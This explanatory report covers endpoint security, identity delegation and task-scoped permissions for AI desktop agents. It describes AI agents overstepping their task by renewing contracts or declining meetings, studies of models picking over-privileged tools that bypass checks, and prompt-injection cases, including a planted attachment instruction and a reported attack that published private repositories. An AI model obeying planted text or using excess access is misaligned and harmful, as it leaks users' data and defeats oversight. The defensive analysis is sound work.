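# Endpoint security, audit trails and human override for AI agents on workplace desktops

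## What desktop agents are and whose authority they use

A desktop agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a person's computer, such as opening files, clicking buttons or sending mail. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user text and leaves the user to act on it, a desktop agent acts with delegated authority, meaning permission to act on behalf of an employee or a company. Companies built the security of their endpoints, the laptops and desktops at the edge of their networks, around the person who logs in. Much of that security cannot distinguish an email sent by the agent from one sent by the person.

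By autumn 2026 such agents were ordinary office software. Microsoft has sold Copilot Cowork, the agent in its Microsoft 365 suite, worldwide since June. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 used it, a count of companies rather than individual users. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview*, from September, the agent sends email, schedules meetings, edits spreadsheets and posts in Teams, and can start work on a schedule or when a message arrives. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work do similar work. Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026) reported the launch of ChatGPT Work in July. According to McNeal's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026), it runs on phones, the web and desktops and handles tasks lasting hours.

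Vendors announce features before companies can switch them on. In November, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Autopilot, Microsoft's always-running agent, was starting to reach early-access customers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at that conference and found 76 generally available, most of them for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform rather than Word, Excel or Outlook.

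Even a small errand shows the security problem. A finance manager asks an agent to move Thursday's client review, update a forecast spreadsheet and email the client the new time. The manager then leaves for two hours.

### How the agent works through the task

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It gives the model instructions and tools and carries out the actions that the model requests. For the finance manager's errand, the cycle runs roughly like this:

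1. The harness sends the model the manager's request, any standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to do one thing. Here it asks for Thursday's calendar entries.
3. The harness carries out the call, using credentials that it holds or can borrow. The model itself never touches the calendar.
4. The harness adds the result, a list of meetings, to the text in front of the model.
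5. The model processes the enlarged text and requests the next step, perhaps a search for free times on Friday. The cycle repeats until the model returns a closing message in place of a tool call.

An agent's plan takes effect through tool calls, so Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that security decisions should be made at that point. They treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal, and say another component must decide whether the manager's authority covers it. If the harness executes whatever the model requests, the model is in effect the authorisation system. The paper is a narrative review of 89 sources with no new experiment, but its argument follows from the structure of the loop.

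The loop also changes what influences the agent. The manager's request is one sentence, but after ten turns the agent is also working from calendar entries, an email thread with the client and the contents of a workbook, much of it written by other people. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do.

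What the agent does while the manager is away depends on how approvals are set up. Microsoft's overview says users approve each action before it happens, but Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* allows for approvals given in advance, so that scheduled tasks can run unattended. A Windows 11 Forum tutorial from October, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, covers a setting that lets the agent take actions automatically. Claude Cowork users can approve actions themselves, leave most of them to an automated check, or skip approvals. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* advises them to supervise closely when the work involves money or messages sent in their name. The finance manager may therefore return to find the task half-finished and waiting for approval, or finished, with the email already read by the client.

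### Where the agent runs and how it reaches applications

A local agent's harness runs on the employee's machine. The model usually runs elsewhere, so prompts, file contents and tool results may still travel to the model's provider. A remote agent's harness runs on a server, which the provider or the employer may operate, and the agent can keep working after the laptop closes. Neither arrangement guarantees isolation. As OpenAI's guide points out, a harness is not a sandbox, and what the agent can reach depends on the operating system and the controls around it.

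Current products combine cloud and local operation. Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud, and CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide* reported that tasks continue when the user's device is off. It cannot open files on the local disk, but it can control the Edge browser on the employee's machine. Claude Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers and reaches local files, the browser and the screen through a desktop app. This arrangement is recent, and on individual plans some tasks begun before 6 October 2026 ran on the user's computer. An IT department that assessed the product that summer would therefore have assessed a different design. Nová reported in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* that Microsoft plans to let Copilot on Windows 11 move local files and change system settings, partly with models that run on the PC.

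If the finance manager's forecast is in OneDrive, Copilot Cowork can edit it while the laptop is closed. Software on the laptop may not detect the edit, because it happens between two cloud services. If the forecast is in a folder on the laptop, Copilot Cowork cannot reach it, and Claude Cowork can reach it only if the manager has connected the folder and left the desktop app open.

Desktop agents use applications through connectors or by operating the screen, and many products do both. Connectors are components that give an agent access to an application or service. They are often built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to models. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), written for a Windows preview, describes screen-operating agents that use vision to "click, type and scroll like a human would".

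A connector call specifies an operation and its arguments, such as updating a calendar entry with a new start time. An administrator can offer the calendar connector and withhold the one for mail, and the harness can inspect each request before it goes out. A click carries much less information, because the same click might save a draft or submit a payment depending on what is on the screen. But a screen-operating agent can use nearly any application the employee can open, with no integration work.

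In *Copilot Cowork browser use*, Nopanen (2026) describes trying this in August. The agent built another agent through a web interface, ran it, turned the output into a report and emailed the result. Some attempts failed, once because the agent could not find the right data source on the page. These were one practitioner's trials of a preview feature, so they are weak evidence about failure rates. They do show that an agent can go from a web page to a document to an outgoing email within a single conversation. Browser use needs an active session on the employee's machine, so it does not work in scheduled background tasks.

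### Why a login no longer shows who chose the action

Endpoint security has long assumed that actions taken from a person's account were taken by that person. When someone logs in, the programs in that session generally get that person's rights, and an email sent from the finance manager's account is taken to be from the finance manager. Malware or a colleague at an unlocked keyboard can make that assumption wrong, but defenders have been able to treat those cases as intrusions and look for signs such as an unknown program, a strange location or a login in the middle of the night.

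A desktop agent produces none of those signs. The company installed it, the employee started it, and it does the sort of thing that employees do. In the clearest case, Copilot Cowork's browser feature, the agent works in a hidden Edge tab with the employee's own sign-ins and cookies. Microsoft states that it has "exactly the same access" to websites as the employee browsing by hand. The company's web filters, sign-in rules and data loss prevention policies, which block certain movements of sensitive data, still apply and limit what the agent can do. But these controls check the identity, device, site and data, and in this errand those checks give the same results whether the manager or the agent is at work, so they can't show whether the manager chose this particular action.

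Older automation raised a milder form of this problem. A spreadsheet macro also runs under its user's account, but somebody wrote its steps beforehand, and an auditor can read them. An agent chooses its steps while it runs. Surapani and colleagues describe this as separating roles that conventional applications kept together: one party asks for the task, a model selects the action, a runtime holds the credentials, and a service receives the request. The service can therefore verify the credentials without having any information about the task.

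The user is still responsible for what the agent does. Microsoft tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." A log that records only the account name would support holding the user responsible, even for an email that the manager never saw. One response is to give the agent its own account, as Microsoft's Windows preview did, so that its actions can be distinguished from the user's.

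### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege, a rule much older than desktop agents, is that a user or program gets only the permissions its job needs. A manager's account typically holds far more permissions than the finance manager's errand requires.

| Part of the errand | What it needs | What the manager's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Move the client review | See free times for the attendees; change one calendar entry | Move, decline or cancel any meeting in the calendar |
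| Update the forecast | Read the new figures; edit one workbook | Open and edit budgets, payroll summaries, board papers and every other file within the manager's access |
| Email the client | Find one address; send one message to one recipient | Read the whole mailbox; write to anyone, with any attachment |
| Nothing | Nothing | Post in Teams, search company files, use the expense, HR and banking sites |
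| Time | About two hours | As long as the account stays active |

Even the middle column is hard to fix in advance. The manager did not say which figures to use, so the agent has to search for them and will read some irrelevant material along the way. Applying least privilege to an agent therefore involves judging how much searching a task deserves, although this task does not require the ability to email strangers.

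Microsoft's statements about its own products differ on how far to limit an agent. For browser use, Microsoft offers reassurance that the agent's reach never exceeds the employee's. Its Windows principles also limit the agent to the user's rights, but they call for agent privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound" as well. Limiting an agent to the user's rights stops it from becoming an administrator, but doesn't prevent anything in the third column of the table, because those rights already allow all of it.

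OpenAI's guide distinguishes an agent's reach from its blast radius, the harm it could still do with all enforced controls in place. If the agent has full use of the manager's account and nothing else restrains it, the two are nearly the same. Requiring approval for outgoing mail reduces the blast radius, but the agent can still read payroll data, and that data could still leave by other routes.

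Excess permission becomes more dangerous when outsiders can influence how the agent uses it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The client in the example cannot open the finance department's folders, but the agent can, and it also reads the client's email. If something in that email leads the agent to attach the full forecast to its reply, the client has obtained the file through the manager's authority without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

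Prompt injection, the usual way to confuse this kind of deputy, is text in a document, message or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the loop gives the model the manager's request and the client's email as parts of the same text. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority. They say a system should check two things at each tool call: what authority the user passed to the agent, and whether the content that prompted the action was allowed to prompt it. The manager's login helps only with the first check.

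### Three causes of harm

The errand can go wrong in three ways, and from the outside they may look identical.

The agent may make a mistake while trying to do what the manager asked. It might move a review with a different client who has a similar name, update last quarter's copy of the forecast, or give the client the new time in the wrong time zone. Tighter permissions would prevent some of these mistakes, such as the edit to the wrong file, but not the email with the wrong time, because the manager authorised the agent to send that email.

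An agent may also exceed its task. OpenAI's guide gives a hypothetical example in which an agent processing invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Renewing it would keep the invoices moving, and both the vendor and the amount may be permitted. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal serves the task, and pay. A similar problem arises in the finance manager's calendar if another meeting already occupies the Friday slot. Copilot Cowork can clear conflicts by declining meetings, with a note to the organiser. Two managers could reasonably disagree about whether "move the review" includes permission to decline another meeting, and the less clear the request, the harder it is to tell whether the agent made an error or exceeded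 its task.

Hostile content may also redirect the agent. For example, an attachment to the client's thread contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to send the forecast to an outside address, and the agent complies. Unlike an agent making an honest mistake, an attacker can deliberately choose the most damaging action within the agent's reach and keep rewording the text until an attempt succeeds. Measured success rates vary widely with the agent and the attack.

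Microsoft's user guidance lists unintended actions and prompt injection as separate risks, but it groups errors and excesses together as unintended actions. Errors and excesses are worth separating because different controls catch them. Checking the email's content, or being able to correct it afterwards, helps with an error such as the wrong time zone. A permission that covers only one calendar entry prevents an excess such as declining the other meeting, however sensible the agent's inference. The company needs a different control for the planted line in the attachment, one that holds even when the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. An example is a rule outside the model that lets this task send mail only to the client.

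## Giving an agent its own identity

When the finance manager's agent moves Thursday's client review, the calendar service checks whether the change is allowed and then records who made it. The check and the record both depend on how the agent signs in. It can use the manager's session, share a service account with other agents, or have its own identity, which the company links to the manager.

### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

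Borrowing the manager's session takes the least work, because the agent uses the applications the manager is already signed in to. If the agent moves a meeting, the calendar's log records that the manager moved it from the usual laptop. IT can uninstall the agent, but it can't disable the agent's account without locking out the manager, because the two share it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, meaning that the program is indistinguishable from the person within the rights it receives.

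A service account is a login that belongs to a program, and companies have long used such accounts for jobs like nightly backups. If all the finance department's agents share one, the log distinguishes agents from people, but the entry for the moved meeting doesn't show which manager asked for it. IT can disable the account without locking out any employee, but doing so stops all the agents at once. The account also needs access to every calendar those managers might want changed, so each agent has more access than its own user. OpenAI advises against shared credentials for agents.

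When an agent has its own identity, the log can name both the agent and the manager it is acting for. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while acting for someone else. IT can disable the agent while the manager keeps working, or end that manager's delegation while the agent keeps working for others. Delegation takes more setup, and the log is useful only if the services the agent connects to record both names.

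### Delegation step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program get limited access to someone's account without learning the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it sends to a service with its requests. RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth by Jones and colleagues, describes how a program exchanges one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020, before today's desktop agents existed.

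For the calendar part of the errand, delegation could run like this:

1. The manager signs in to the company's identity service and receives a token that identifies the manager.
2. The agent platform creates a task. OpenAI's guide describes a task token tied to the person who asked and to the running agent, with the permitted purpose and scope. RFC 8693 has no such step, so the company or its vendor has to add it.
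3. The harness asks the identity service for access to the calendar. Its request contains the manager's token (the "subject token"), a token for the agent (the "actor token"), the service it wants to reach and the access it wants there.
4. The identity service validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager. The manager's token can include a "may_act" field that identifies the permitted agent.
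5. The identity service issues a new, short-lived token for the calendar service that identifies both the manager and the agent. In one of the RFC's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.
6. The harness presents the token to the calendar service, which makes its own decision about the request. To email the client, the harness has to go back for another token.

The actor token is optional. If a developer omits it, the exchange results in impersonation instead of delegation, and in the RFC's example, the new token identifies only the person. Jones and colleagues also warn against letting programs exchange tokens without proving their own identity, because a thief could then trade one stolen token for others.

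The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the manager's token doesn't cancel the agent's unless the company's system passes the cancellation on. For work that continues while the user is away, such as a two-hour errand, the identity service can also issue a refresh token, which lets the harness obtain new access after the original credential expires. A refresh token needs more protection than a token that lasts a minute.

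### The token that moves the meeting

RFC 8693 puts the agent's identity in a field called "act", short for actor. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, puts much the same information in different fields. The table combines the RFC's fields with those in Microsoft's reference for agent tokens, with values invented for the errand.

| What the calendar service learns | Field in RFC 8693 | Field in Entra | Value for the errand |
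|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the agent uses | `sub` | `oid`, with `idtyp` set to "user" | The finance manager |
| Who is acting | `act`, containing the agent's own `sub` | `azp` or `appid`, with code 11 in `xms_act_fct` | The office agent |
| Which service should accept the token | `aud` | `aud` | The calendar service |
| What access it gives | `scope` | `scp` | Read and change the manager's calendar |
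| Who issued it | `iss` | `iss`, with `tid` for the company | The company's identity service |
| When it stops working | `exp` | `exp` | Five minutes after issue |

In the Entra version, the token holds the agent's ID in the field that normally holds the requesting application's ID, and only the code 11 marks that application as an agent. Without that code, a log entry for the agent would look like one for any unfamiliar application acting for the manager, such as a new mail app on the manager's phone.

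Nothing in the table refers to Thursday's review. The same token would let the agent cancel that meeting or any other in the manager's calendar. Naming the user in a token doesn't narrow what the token permits, so that has to be done separately. Tokens aren't necessarily short-lived either. Microsoft's sample token for an agent acting without a user is valid for about eight hours.

The token depends on a parent object that Microsoft calls a blueprint, which is a template for a group of agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of engineering notes, the blueprint holds the credentials and the individual agent identities have none. In the exchange described in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the blueprint first proves its own identity and obtains an intermediate token for one agent. The agent submits that token along with the manager's token,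 and Entra checks that the manager's token was meant for this blueprint and that the intermediate token belongs to this agent. Like an RFC 8693 request, this request combines proof of the person with proof of the agent, though its format is different.

In this flow, an administrator approves permissions on the blueprint, and its agents inherit them. An individual agent can't request the manager's consent. The approval behind the calendar change may therefore be months old and cover every agent made from that blueprint. How selectively IT can cut off access depends on how many identities it created. If the whole finance department uses one agent identity, disabling that identity stops the agent for everyone there.

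Entra also lets an agent act entirely as itself, with its own permissions or its own user account. Microsoft suggests this for scheduled tasks and for sending email from the agent's mailbox. The client in the errand would receive a message from the agent, which is more honest than sending it in the manager's name. But the token's subject would be the agent, and the fields that Microsoft lists for this case don't identify the manager, so the company has to record the link to the manager somewhere else. If the agent uses its own user account, the token's type is also set to "user", as it is for a person, and a separate code, 13, marks the account as an agent's.

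These accounts are too cumbersome to create for each task. According to Microsoft's engineering notes, each account needs a Microsoft 365 licence to get a mailbox, setup can take up to 24 hours, and a deleted account still counts against the company's directory quota for about 60 days. It makes more sense to give the agent a lasting identity and identify each task in a token or log entry.

A recognised agent identity allows rules that apply only to agents. According to the same notes, Microsoft refuses to grant agent identities some high-risk permissions, such as the right to change any object in the company's directory. An administrator can also write sign-in rules for one agent or for a whole blueprint. Neither control is possible when the agent acts through the manager's session.

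### The IETF draft

The IETF has no finished standard for agent identity, but it has a proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The proposal treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identifier, and describes how to combine existing standards without defining a new protocol. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and an expiring credential that is cryptographically bound to it. When an agent works for someone, its OAuth token has the agent in the "client_id" field and the person in "sub".

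Kasselman and colleagues' last version of the proposal dates from July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the proposal, and by 9 September a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced their text. The group will develop the document, and its content can still change. The July version was meant as an informational document, a category that doesn't set standards.

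Yaron Sheffer supported the draft in a June review but argued that its model suits programs that a company builds and runs itself (quoted in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*). A company that buys an agent may be unable to verify the software, give it credentials or control when its identity ends. This objection matters a great deal for office agents, since most companies will buy them from a vendor. A company whose staff use Claude Cowork can decide which accounts to connect, but it has much less control over the software on Anthropic's servers. Sheffer also found nothing in the draft on how to retire an agent's credentials or how long to keep its identifier for later investigations. The July version still describes only issuing and renewing credentials.

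### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues state that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, a rule Sheffer had asked for in the June review. If a password or token is in the text the model processes, an attacker can use prompt injection to try to make the model repeat it in a reply or put it in a web request.

The harness carries out the tool calls, so it can add the token as it sends each request and keep it out of the text that goes to the model. Bu goes further and proposes a separate component that holds the credentials, accepts only narrow requests and can refuse them. OpenAI similarly suggests a credential manager that issues short-lived tokens and keeps them out of the model's context.

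This protects the credential from theft but doesn't prevent misuse. Unless another control stops it, the harness will attach a valid token even to a request prompted by a planted instruction. The rule is also harder to keep on a desktop than on a server, because a desktop agent reads files and looks at screens. However carefully the harness stores its own tokens, the agent may come across a password in an old onboarding email.

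The damage a leaked credential can do depends on its type. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, long strings that give a program access to a service. An API key works for whoever holds it, does not identify its user and often stays valid for a long time. They prefer short-lived credentials, and describe ways for the agent to prove with each request that it holds a matching private key, so that a copied credential is of little use without that private key.

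### Agent accounts on Windows

Entra identifies an agent to company services. Windows needs its own way to distinguish the agent from the person at the keyboard, and Microsoft announced a preview of this in October 2025. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) describes giving the agent a separate standard account on the PC and running the applications it controls under that account. The user can share folders with the agent as they would with a colleague on the same PC. Microsoft says permissions given to one agent don't automatically apply to others.

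Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) extended the idea to agents that run in separate Windows sessions. Windows gives each session either a local identity or one backed by Entra, and attributes all activity in the session to that identity. A local identity is enough to distinguish the agent from the manager in the PC's own records. The company needs an Entra-backed identity to manage the agent centrally or recognise it at a cloud service.

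For agents that stay in the user's session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging, in which Windows labels the processes and tokens that an agent uses. Its example is GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, rather than an agent that handles mail and calendars. A tag can show which actions came from the agent, but it doesn't create a separate account that IT could disable.

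Microsoft has released the cloud part of this system, but much of the Windows part was still in preview or only planned, according to the company's 2026 material.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Entra agent identities | Generally available since 1 May 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents, cloud PCs reserved for agents | Generally available by June 2026 |
| Separate agent accounts on Windows 11 | Experimental preview announced in October 2025, off by default |
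| Agent sessions with a local or Entra-backed identity | Early preview announced in June 2026, at first without an interactive desktop |
| Tagging of agent-driven processes | Described as something Windows can do, with no release date |
| Entra telling agent from human actions in a user's session | Described in the future tense |

Microsoft says that agents on the cloud PCs never reuse or impersonate a user's credentials. This is the clearest separation of agent and user identities in the table, and it comes from moving the agent off the employee's machine.

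In November Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management service, since May. Registration puts an agent in an inventory, so the figure doesn't show how many of those agents sign in with their own identity and how many still use an employee's session.

### The nearest equivalents on macOS and in Google Workspace

On a Mac, IT can run an agent in a separate standard user account, with its own files and its own name in local records. macOS also grants permission to record the screen or control other applications app by app, so IT can withdraw those permissions from the agent's app without changing the employee's account. Neither control changes the name on an email that the agent sends from the employee's mail account.

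Google Workspace comes closest to delegation when an employee authorises an app through OAuth. Google's logs then record both the app and the user, and an administrator can revoke access for that app alone. Domain-wide delegation is much broader. An administrator allows a service account to act as any user in the company, within a list of permissions. The service account names an employee in its request and receives a token that lets it act as that employee. This is impersonation as RFC 8693 defines it, and one stolen key could expose every mailbox the permissions cover.

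### When the agent still appears as the user

An agent's identity is useful only to the services that receive it. If an agent has its own Windows account but uses a browser signed in to the calendar as the manager, Windows attributes the browser to the agent, while the calendar service records the manager. An investigator would have to match the two logs by time. Even that wouldn't be possible with Copilot Cowork's browser feature if Windows doesn't tag the agent's activity, because the browser belongs to the manager.

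A company that wants the agent's name in its calendar and mail logs therefore has reason to prefer connectors that use on-behalf-of tokens, and to use screen control only for applications that have no connector. Connectors can also lose the name. Some may use one shared account for all their users, and others may pass the agent's token straight to the next service. Kasselman and colleagues advise against passing the token on because it makes the token easier to steal, and they recommend exchanging it for a new one.

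The standards don't yet fit together well. According to Microsoft's engineering notes from May, MCP, the common connector standard, requires a program to name the service it wants a token for in a "resource" field, but Entra ignored that field and worked out the service from the requested permissions. Developers therefore could not rely on the field to limit a token to one service.

### When agents use other agents

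The manager's agent may pass the calendar job to a scheduling sub-agent, which calls a connector, which calls the calendar. RFC 8693 lets a token record this chain by nesting "act" fields. The outermost field identifies the connector, the next identifies the scheduling sub-agent, and the innermost identifies the manager's agent. The manager remains the token's subject.

Under the RFC, however, the calendar service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, and earlier actors are listed for information only. The calendar service therefore can't refuse a request because a nested entry names a scheduling agent the company distrusts. Instead, the identity service has to refuse when the connector asks for its token.

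Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should shrink at each handover, and note that delegation between agents can branch and merge. Nested fields can record only a single line of actors. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that even for a single line, RFC 8693 has no common rules for how services should preserve and check the chain. They propose six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that there is also no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token. Both papers are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed. For now, a company that combines agents from several vendors has to run a test task and check whose names appear in the last service's log.

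## Limiting permissions to the task

A token that names both the finance manager and the agent still lets the agent cancel every meeting in the manager's calendar. The company has to decide separately what the agent may do. Companies usually base that decision on the employee's role, which gives an agent far more access than a single task needs.

### Why a role is too broad

Everyone in a role typically gets every permission the job might require over a year, because reissuing permissions for each task would take too much staff time. Much of that access goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

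Unused access is riskier when an agent has it, because a mistaken inference or a planted instruction can lead the agent to use it. Role-based permissions are also the same for trivial and sensitive tasks. In an example from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent summarising a README file gets the same engineering permissions as an agent debugging a production failure.

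In a coding example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent connected to GitHub with one common type of token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a planted instruction led such an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. A token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented this, but it would have been useless for the next task, fixing a failing build.

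An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs when the task starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this makes task-by-task permissions practical for agents, although they never were for employees.

### Three limits that all have to agree

A task grant is a set of permissions issued for one task and withdrawn when the task ends. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as part of the user's authority, passed to the agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. The agent's effective authority is therefore an intersection:

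effective authority = user's rights ∩ organisation's ceiling for the agent ∩ task grant

An action is allowed only if the user's rights, the company's ceiling for agents and the task grant all permit it. The finance manager may open payroll files, but if the company bars agents from payroll, no task grant can let the agent in. The manager's rights and the company's ceiling may both allow email to any client, but a grant that names one client limits the agent to that client. If a grant mistakenly includes a board folder that the manager can't open, the agent can't open it either. Checking the user's rights is especially important when the agent has its own account, because the manager could otherwise use the agent to reach files that the manager isn't allowed to open.

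*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a model in which each limit on an agent's authority can only narrow the others. For example, an organisation's policy can reduce the authority that a user has declared for an agent but can't add to it.

Permission for one step doesn't extend to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats reading a record, disclosing it to an outside processor and delivering the finished work as separate decisions. An agent allowed to open a forecast still needs separate permission to send it to anyone.

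### Five places to put a limit

| Level | Limit for the errand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The harness offers calendar, workbook and mail tools, but no payment or HR tools | The mail tool can write to anyone |
| Single call | The agent may change a calendar entry but not delete one | It changes the wrong entry |
| Arguments | Mail goes only to the client's address, and edits only to one file path | The email contains the wrong time |
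| Data returned | The calendar shows when people are free, without meeting titles or notes | The agent still learns who is busy when |
| Sub-agent's share | A scheduling sub-agent gets calendar access and no mail | Several sub-agents together exceed a shared limit |

Hiding a tool is the simplest of these limits, since the model isn't given a description of it. But this doesn't narrow what the tool's credential allows, so the agent may still be able to reach the same function through a browser or another tool. The set of tools can also change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a read-only connector, and advises keeping new actions disabled until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

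Argument limits restrict details such as the recipient, file path or payment amount, so they are much more precise than permission to use a function. As Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, permission to use a mail-sending function doesn't specify which mail the agent may send. Argument limits suit connector calls, which include these details. For an agent that operates the screen, the company may have to block the whole application or require approval.

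Many permission systems return all the requested data once they approve a request. Filtering the response is worth the extra work because confidential text that never reaches the model can't end up in an email. Filtering can also remove text written by outsiders, such as the notes in a meeting invitation, along with any instructions planted there.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires an agent that hands over part of a task to pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Wei and Xiong add that every condition on the original grant must carry over, including its expiry. Even with these limits, two sub-agents that each inherit permission for one purchase can make two purchases between them, so they need a shared counter that reserves the allowance before either one pays.

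### A test of task-based scoping

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation tested whether software could choose suitable permissions from a task description. It used 600 synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email, and the permissions were weighted by risk.

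The design had three layers. A fixed role ceiling set the maximum permissions for each department. A classifier then predicted which permissions a request needed, and a set of rules removed certain dangerous combinations. The classifier was a small language model that a company could run itself. Noyan trained it on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The baseline gave every task all 15 permissions.

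| Layers in use | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Few companies give every employee every permission, so the role ceiling is a more realistic starting point than the baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the risk-weighted permissions that remained under the ceiling. These percentages also count permissions that the tasks needed, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, entirely because of two false denials.

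False denials are the main practical obstacle. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for deployment needed fewer than 10% false denials and an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten granted permissions were correct. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, wrongly denied permissions in 11% of tasks and granted unnecessary ones in 42%. The trained classifier granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks at comparable settings. At these rates, a manager who leaves an agent working for two hours would often return to a stalled task.

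In a further analysis, Noyan reduced both kinds of error by using a fixed list of allowed cases, instead of the classifier, for decisions about external email. False denials fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940. Much of the remaining error came from coarse permissions such as "read a database", which covers both harmless and highly sensitive tables.

All 600 requests were legitimate, so the 84.4% figure measures the removal of permissions, not the share of attacks stopped. Noyan assumes the classifier can be trusted but acknowledges that it will grant too much if an attacker can alter the task description.

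### What models do when a more powerful tool is available

Narrow permissions would matter less if models reliably picked the least powerful tool that worked. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models with simulated tools in eight fields, including business, healthcare and coding. Parkinson and colleagues, citing the study in their elastic-privilege paper, report that 6 of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios.

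Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, three with ordinary permissions and three with excessive ones. For instance, a model could change an employee's line manager through the normal HR form or by writing directly to the employee database, which skipped the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if, within five turns, the model used a tool with excessive permissions before trying all the ordinary ones.

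The rate reached 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but stayed below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably lower the rate. It fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another.

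In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found that the original measure misses many cases. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after all three ordinary tools have failed once, even though each would have worked on a second try. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 used excessive permissions in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. The rates also depend on the test set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

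The rerun also tested a simple remedy: labelling each tool with its privilege level and telling the model to prefer the lowest. For Qwen3.5-397B, this cut the original measure from 38.4% to 2.9%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one even without the remedy, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually failed because it reported the errors and stopped instead of retrying.

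These were simulations with older models, so the percentages may not apply to current office agents. But calendar and mail services do fail temporarily, and an agent can't switch to a more powerful tool it has no permission to use.

### Elastic least privilege

Permissions that are too narrow prevent an agent from doing useful work, while broad ones give it more authority than it needs. In response, Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily gain more within limits set by its owner. In their illustrative settings, permission to read a resource lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write to it lasts at most 20.

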